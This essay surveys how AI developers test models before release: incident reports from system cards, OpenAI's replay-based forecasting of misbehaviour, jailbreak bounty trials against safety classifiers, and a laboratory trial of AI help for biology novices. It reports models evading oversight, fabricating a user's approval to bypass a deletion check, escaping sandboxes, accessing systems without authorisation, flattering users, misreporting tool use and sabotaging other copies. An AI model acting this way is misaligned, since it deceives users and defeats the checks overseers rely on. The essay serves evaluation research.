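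Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes an accidental test in which a faulty set-up put several copies of the model to work on maths problems in the same workspace. The copies killed one another's processes, and some disguised their own processes or launched decoys to keep them from being killed. An audit of a single copy working alone could not have produced this behaviour, and the monitoring software found only one instance of it.

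In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported that the model had made up a quotation from the user to get past a check that required the user's approval for a deletion. The card also acknowledges that outside testers, not the company's own evaluations, caught several recent problems. In one of thousands of trials, a partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in an earlier run of the same evaluation, but nobody had looked for it then.

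Other incidents were more serious. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during external cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

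Anthropic now says that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well in any feasible number of audit sessions, and that this is an inherent limit of behavioural testing. That seems right as long as nobody knows what triggers the behaviour. During training of the model behind Fable 5.1, reviewers noticed that a small fraction of tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, which rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic then built a separate test around such login screens. Every Claude model it tried guessed at credentials in 100% of runs, and at that rate a handful of runs is enough to detect the behaviour.

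## Replaying past conversations: OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The new version had passed offline tests and a small trial with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Staff changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

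Before launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear). In the trial with a small number of users, the new version's ratings and usage looked good. OpenAI trusted those figures over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

A longer trial might not have helped. OpenAI thinks one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating. The company also said, in a statement Willison (2025) quotes, that it had not fully accounted for how users' interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time".

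OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the figures look good, and to sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. A volunteer phase takes calendar time, but in June 2026 the company described a method that gets some of the same evidence from past conversations.

### How a replay works

The method is called Deployment Simulation, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

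1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a model already in use, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Keep everything up to that point and have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a set of grading instructions for each known kind, and have another model grade the replies. The share of replies that show the misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
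5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

Anthropic did something similar when it replayed a week of staff prompts as part of its 24-hour test. OpenAI's version is much larger and produces forecasts the company can check.

The first four steps suit a short testing window because machines can write the replies in parallel, and the conversations and most of the grading instructions exist before the model does. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which covers customer service agents at the bank Nubank, reports that batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes. Most of the engineering effort went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems.

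The fifth step can't be hurried. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI measured real behaviour from 7 to 21 days after release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content and lying about tools.

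They first tested whether the simulation could predict if each kind of misbehavior would become more or less common with the next model. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, got it right in 7 (54%). Both percentages are rough because there were so few cases. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremism, where it recorded no violations by any model and so gave no direction. The difficult prompts cover only some of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across all 20, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

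Adding the smaller changes to the 13 cases gives 27, of which the simulation got 20 right and the usual test 16. The 92% therefore somewhat overstates how reliable the simulation would be for a release decision, because nobody knows beforehand which changes will be large.

Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast is 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were much larger, including some for GPT-5.4.

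| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | 1.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 | 3.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | 21 |

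The forecast caught the threefold rise in lies about tools. For the last three rows, though, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave just like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate. Across all 20 kinds, the simulation beat that assumption in 11, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, so it is probably most useful as a warning of large changes.

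The forecasts in the table were also made after GPT-5.4 was released. The team had registered a first set on 6 March 2026, but improved the simulation after the release and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until 21 April, so the new forecasts were still blind.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. If the simulation were perfect, the misbehaviour rates would match the real ones, apart from random variation. They often didn't match, and this explained most of the largest errors. Without this mismatch, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, a difference it has since corrected.

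OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a median mismatch of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. But the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI could no longer fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI keeps improving the simulation, it will take longer to build up a track record.

### New misbehaviour and suspicion of tests

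Calculator hacking, which has the worst result in the table, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that OpenAI knew of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on a simulated GPT-5.1 release and concluded that the search would have revealed the behaviour before the real release. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

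A replay might also have caught GPT-4o's flattery. Users noticed it within days, so even a small sample of replies would probably have contained many examples. Catching it would still have required that someone measured flattery or that an automated search flagged it as a new behavior.

Models rarely recognize replayed chats as tests, which is a clear advantage over invented scenarios. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and close to 100% of ordinary evaluations.

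### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The rare dishonest behaviour that Anthropic's monitoring found in Claude Mythos Preview would be below that limit. By the rule of three, catching a behaviour that occurs once in ten million replies would take about 30 million replays.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, presents a method for predicting such failures before any appear. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply on one attempt in ten thousand. The researchers call the chance of compliance the prompt's elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies to the same prompt or, with less compute, by using the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful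 answer.

Most of the danger comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities. Let $p_n$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that the highest levels roughly follow

$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = a + b\ln n,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test. In practice, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by the same factor.

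Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Then $-\ln p_n$ has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 prompts, so the worst of them should produce a failure about 2% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each might well have shown no failures.

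The main experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, while those from a simpler statistical model were too low in 72%. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to tell a negligible risk from one that needs fixing before release.

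This saves a great deal of sampling, but it requires evaluators to know which behaviour they are looking for. It also assumes that the test prompts and later prompts are of the same kind, which was true in the experiments because one model generated them all from the same instructions. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start asking for different things, and they never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand.

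### Users who cannot answer back

OpenAI describes Deployment Simulation as a complement to red teaming and other targeted tests. It can replace some of the time spent waiting to see how a model behaves in real use, mainly for fairly common misbehaviour in familiar kinds of chat.

The simulation stops after one reply, so the user never responds to the new model. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That is some reassurance, but simulating more turns presumably means having a model play the user, and a simulated user may not grow attached to a chatbot as a person might. Users' reactions could matter for emotional reliance, which the forecast put at a third of its real rate. However, the simulation had technical faults at the time, which may have caused that error.

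OpenAI has a separate test in which a model plays a difficult user and the conversation develops from there. On mental health, the share of acceptable replies fell from 98.5% for GPT-5.4 to 82.0% for GPT-5.5, then rose to 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. The conversations are deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in real use. Neither this test nor Deployment Simulation can measure effects on users that build up over weeks, because that requires a study with people.

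Old conversations also contain only what people asked of older models. This caused fairly small errors in the forecasts for GPT-5.4, but that model was closely related to GPT-5.2 and used in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Their sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

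In real use, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. The team now thinks it should have replayed only the most recent conversations. A developer that waits for real use faces the same difficulty, because a low misbehaviour rate in the first week may not last.

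External evaluators usually can't see private conversations. To test how well public ones would work instead, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the replays correctly showed which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a weak signal, but outside testers can prepare the conversations before their testing window opens.

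### Agents and simulated tools

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second model simulate the results of the agent's actions.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulator had little information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only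 access to some network services. The judge may have missed differences that the agent would notice.

The GPT-5.6 card includes a partial check against real use. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the new model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol already in internal use, so the forecast did not rely only on an older model's conversations.

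OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks. The monitoring software flagged 73 serious cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for GPT-6 Astra, a fall of 53%. With so few cases, the true fall could plausibly be between about 30% and 70%.

Astra also seemed to suspect a test more often than the chat results suggest. Its written reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI notes that the original sessions came from several models, and gives more weight to the judge test, in which simulated sessions passed as real 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

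This only partly resolves the concern, because the monitoring software relies on a model's written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the software no longer detects, and replaying more tasks would not correct for that.

OpenAI still depends on real use to find some problems. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a long-running model because limited internal use had revealed failures that pre-deployment tests missed.

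## Red teaming of safeguards: Anthropic's classifier trials

Developers use red teaming to test a model's safeguards because past conversations, like those OpenAI replays, contain few determined attempts to defeat them. Anthropic's trials of Constitutional Classifiers have unusually good timing data because the company reported how many people took part, roughly how long they worked and when they first succeeded.

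Constitutional Classifiers are AI models that screen a chatbot's traffic. In early 2025, one classifier checked what the user sent, another checked the reply as the chatbot wrote it, and either could block the exchange. Anthropic trained them on examples that another model generated from written rules (the constitution) about what to allow and forbid. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field. An untrained person who wanted to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions, so a method that works on only one is much less dangerous.

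### A two-month bounty and a seven-day challenge

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme in which outsiders attacked a prototype. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The company offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found such a method during the programme, which ran for two months according to Anthropic's post announcing the results (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

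The company's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate. The team divided usage logs into blocks of time and counted every block in which a participant sent a query. They chose the block length to fit the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. Their best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high if participants overstated their hours.

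The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict to release. Anthropic then expanded the rules on harmless content, widened the training data, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. The updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test with 10,000 artificial attack prompts, 4.4% succeeded, compared with 86% without classifiers.

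A public challenge followed from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody completed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline. The company left the classifiers unchanged throughout, but added cash prizes on the third day.

| | Bounty programme | Public challenge |
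|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Calendar time | two months | seven days |
| Hours per participant | 26 | 11 |
| Hours per day | about 80 | about 530 |
| First success on all questions | none | day six |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | one |

The challenge accumulated hours nearly seven times as fast as the bounty programme and found what the programme had not, but the conditions differed too much to show that a fast test is better. The bounty programme's prototype blocked far more, and its participants usually got one round of feedback and one retry per report, whereas an automatic grader in the challenge told people straight away whether an answer counted. The participant numbers aren't quite comparable either, because the challenge's figure of 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question, so it probably excludes anyone who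 failed it.

Still, a five-day challenge would have ended without a full success. It is unclear how much of the delay came from the difficulty of the task, since the prizes may have drawn stronger attackers halfway through. Anthropic needed three days after the challenge closed to confirm and publish the results.

### 3,000 hours from 20 people or from 200

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports how long successful attackers worked in later bounty trials of four versions of the system. Against the oldest version, participants found four universal jailbreaks, which took 27 hours on average by their own account. Against a stronger version, participants found only one, after 100 hours. Attackers learn from each blocked attempt what to try next, so much of this time goes to one person's steps that each depend on the one before.

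Suppose a developer pays for 3,000 hours of red teaming. Twenty people would work 150 hours each, which takes almost four weeks at eight hours a day. Two hundred people would work 15 hours each and finish in two days. Now suppose that everyone needs $L$ hours to learn how the safeguard behaves before they have any chance of breaking it, and that after this the group finds a universal jailbreak once per 1,000 hours on average. With $N$ people and $H$ hours in total, only $H - NL$ hours are productive, and the chance of at least one success is

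$$1 - e^{-(H-NL)/1000}$$

as long as $H$ is larger than $NL$. Otherwise it is zero.

| Learning time per person | Productive hours, 20 people | Chance of success | Productive hours, 200 people | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 95% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 5 hours | 2,900 | 94% | 2,000 | 86% |
| 10 hours | 2,800 | 94% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 30 hours | 2,400 | 91% | 0 | 0% |
| 100 hours | 1,000 | 63% | 0 | 0% |

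The success rate and learning times are invented, but the pattern holds for any task that takes time to learn. If the larger group finds nothing in two days, the developer may have learned only that the safeguard holds against people who have each worked on it for 15 hours.

This model leaves out the variety among participants, which is an advantage of a larger group. In the public challenge, about 1% of participants got through all eight questions. If one recruit in 100 has the necessary skill, a random group of 20 has an 18% chance of including such a person, and a group of 200 has an 87% chance. Participants also work unequal hours. Many give up early and a few persist, so a group that averages 15 hours each can include someone who worked 100. A sensible programme would probably start with many people and pay the most promising to continue, but their long individual effort would still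 take weeks.

On the third version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red teamers outside the programme found some, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. This is the clearest evidence that red-teaming hours are not interchangeable, and recruiting more of the same participants might not have closed that gap. Screening applicants is quick by comparison, and Anthropic used a language model to score the applications for its first programme.

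Experts can do some of their learning before a testing window opens. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that sustained work with the same outside teams helped the teams build expertise and uncover more complex weaknesses than single evaluations. Direct access to the classifiers' scores also helped them search more efficiently. An evaluator who has attacked three earlier versions of a safeguard has already done much of $L$, provided the new version resembles the old ones.

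### Repair and retest

When red teamers find a serious weakness, the developer has to confirm it, train a new classifier, check that it doesn't refuse too many harmless requests, and test again. Cunningham and colleagues went through this cycle across four versions. They counted a weakness as high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

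| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier backed by a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one weakness, which took its discoverer 30 hours. The discovery rate is the lowest of the four, but it is based on that one weakness. If the production version were no better than the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The design changes were meant to close known gaps, so an improvement is plausible, but this trial was too small to establish it.

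Each redesign therefore reduces the value of earlier testing. The 695,000 attempts on the oldest version helped Anthropic decide what to fix, but they can't rule out new weaknesses in the replacement. Refusals also need to be measured again. To do this for the production version, Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic for a month, and it flagged 0.05% of requests.

Suppose testers need four working days to find a weakness, and the developer needs five to repair it and check for needless refusals. Three such rounds, followed by a four-day test that finds nothing, take 31 working days, or just over six weeks. Extra staff may speed up the searches and repairs, but these steps must still happen one after another.

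Testing also has to cover the software around the classifiers. One report in the two-month bounty programme looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a fault in the system's setup. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that infrastructure bugs can make a good classifier ineffective. Evaluators can attack an early version of a safeguard, but they can rule out such faults only by testing the configuration that users will get.

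### Expert hours and machine hours

AISI measures safeguards by how long its own experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For requests related to biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards and over seven hours to defeat the later model's. The difference was about 40-fold, partly because a publicly known method worked on the earlier model, while the later one required a new method. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and expected a novice to take far longer than seven hours.

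These times apply only to the kind of request AISI tested. AISI's Xander Davies reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

In 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final configuration because the version it received was set up wrongly.

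AISI's six hours is much less than the 27 to 100 hours that Anthropic's bounty participants reported, but the figures come from different people attacking different safeguards. AISI's figure also doesn't account for what its staff had learned from attacking earlier systems.

Automated attacks are much easier to run in parallel. OpenAI spent the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That would take one chip about 80 years, or 10,000 chips about three days. GPU hours measure computing power, not skill, so they can't be added to or compared with human hours. OpenAI was still testing the safeguards while the model was in limited preview, and planned to keep running automated attacks after the full release.

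Automated attackers are getting better. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But Cunningham and colleagues caution that developers who rely only on automated tests may end up with safeguards tuned to a limited set of attacks, and recommend regular human red teaming as well.

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic used both. An automated attacker with up to 400 turns per attempt succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Most of the tasks were simple and not representative of real attacks. A program can make thousands of attempts at once, but a 400-turn attempt at one minute per turn would still take almost seven hours.

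Fable 5 also went through a public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found two methods that worked on specific tasks, but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic puts the total, including testing by the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff, at thousands of hours in the weeks before launch. The company hasn't said how many hours the most persistent testers spent, and the example above suggests that this may matter as much as the total.

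### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a less guarded version for selected partners. Anthropic shut off both for every customer that Friday evening.

The legal cause of the suspension was an export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the two models, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order. By Anthropic's account, the letter cited national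 security but gave no details of the concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. In its view, the method gave access only to routine defensive work that the classifiers block as a precaution. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another dispute, over an outsider's claim to have broken the safeguards shortly after launch.

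Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

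If the work began after the order, the repair and retest took at most 18 days. That work may not have determined how long the suspension lasted, because the timing of restored access was a legal decision. The government had already approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June, even though that version has fewer safeguards. Anthropic hasn't published how long it took to train or test the classifier.

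Retesting a known method can be very quick. By the rule of three, about 300 independent attempts without a success would give 95% confidence that the method works less than 1% of the time, and a program can run those attempts in parallel. Finding out whether other methods work requires another open-ended search. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic started a new programme for outside researchers to report weaknesses in the model's cyber safeguards.

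Anthropic complied with the order but argued that one narrow weakness should not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that such a standard would stop nearly all releases. AISI's record supports the second point, since no system it had tested would have passed. But a government that hears of a weakness can't tell whether it is narrow without testing it or trusting the developer's judgement.

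In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that might help settle such disputes faster. It has five levels, based on how much a method adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easy it is to obtain. A developer could postpone a repair if the score was low but would be expected to respond immediately if it was high. The scale could save calendar time if it keeps minor findings from delaying a release, but governments and rival companies would first have to agree on the scores.

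## A laboratory trial with novices: AI help in biology

Anthropic built its classifiers because a chatbot might help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The most direct way to measure that help is to put novices in a laboratory and see what they can do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, with 153 people over eight weeks. By the time the results came out, developers had released newer models than those tested.

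### What the trial found

Active Site, a research non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers. Each participant could use the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, and received no teaching or procedure to follow.

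The five tasks were proxies for the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Before the trial began, the team registered the share of people who completed all three core tasks as its main outcome. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates.

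| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the rates observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

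The secondary results lean in favour of AI. Its users succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The difference in cell culture success was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%), but fell just short of significance when the team counted everyone. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely.

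Heavier use of AI did not predict success at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and AI users' opinion of the models' help fell over the weeks.

### Where the time went

The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its authors (METR, 2026). Only the trial's later stages have published dates.

| Stage | Duration | What could shorten it |
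|---|---|---|
| Designing and piloting the tasks | Not published | Reusing the first trial's design |
| Ethics and biosafety approval | Not published | Applying before the model exists |
| Recruitment and training | Not published | Recruiting at several sites at once |
| Laboratory sessions | 58 days | Longer sessions, up to a point |
| Analysis and publication | 180 days | More analysts |

More laboratory space might have shortened the period of laboratory sessions. Participants came in a morning or an afternoon shift so that everyone had a workstation. With twice the space, they could all have worked eight-hour days and finished their 156 hours in about four weeks. Adding participants would not have shortened the period, because each person needs time to learn.

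The full saving is unlikely, though. Cells grow at the same speed however long people work, and a participant whose attempt fails has to start again. Some tasks also depended on earlier ones. Participants had to pass the liquid-measuring task, or spend ten days trying, before starting two of the core tasks, and they needed healthy cells before attempting virus production. Another task opened only at session 23 for logistical reasons, and better planning could remove that delay.

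Extra participants would instead have made the result more precise. With the trial's own standards (a one-sided test at the 5% level and a 90% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs roughly

$$n = 8.6 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates. The rates the team expected give about 72 people per group, close to the 75 it planned for. Detecting a doubling from the actual 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 per group. Five laboratories of the same size could test that many people in the same eight weeks, but the team would have to recruit and train 700 people first.

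Analysis and publication took three times as long as the sessions, though neither has to wait on a biological process. The team had even written its analysis code before learning who was in which group. Some of the remaining time was necessary because an advisory board had to consider whether publishing was safe. A developer could save months by acting on the main result before the paper is written, but the sessions alone take longer than most testing windows.

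### Results for models already replaced

Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five, so the result reflects a changing mix of models. Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 earlier that month, and its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six days after the paper came out.

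The results for the internet-only group should stay useful for a fairly long time, because the difficulty of laboratory work for a beginner changes slowly. Experts had disagreed about that difficulty, and future trials can now use these results as a baseline. The results for the AI group will become outdated much sooner.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026, more than 14 months after the last session. They analysed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a part of the cloning task that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this part right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and that the models had often given wrong advice. Of those 29,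 12 (41%) completed the task.

They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Sixty people in the AI group requested materials. If all of them had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Better cloning advice would also do little for virus production, which only 18% of the AI group completed. Unless newer models also helped with virus production, at most 18% would complete all three core tasks.

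In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) what a repeat of the trial would find. After seeing the 2025 results, they expected little change, with a median forecast for the AI group of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis.

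METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models in each. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding a model is fairly cheap. Another option is a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. Either approach would remove much of the preparation time. But the first full results for any model would still come at least eight weeks after participants got access to it, unless the sessions became more intensive.

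### The proxies that release decisions use

Developers therefore rely on faster tests, such as the planning trial, in which people write a plan or protocol without doing laboratory work. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

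Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, combines several kinds of proxy.

| Test | Size and time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol for making a known virus | 12 biologists using the model, 16 hours each over three days | 4.3 critical errors on average, out of a possible 18 |
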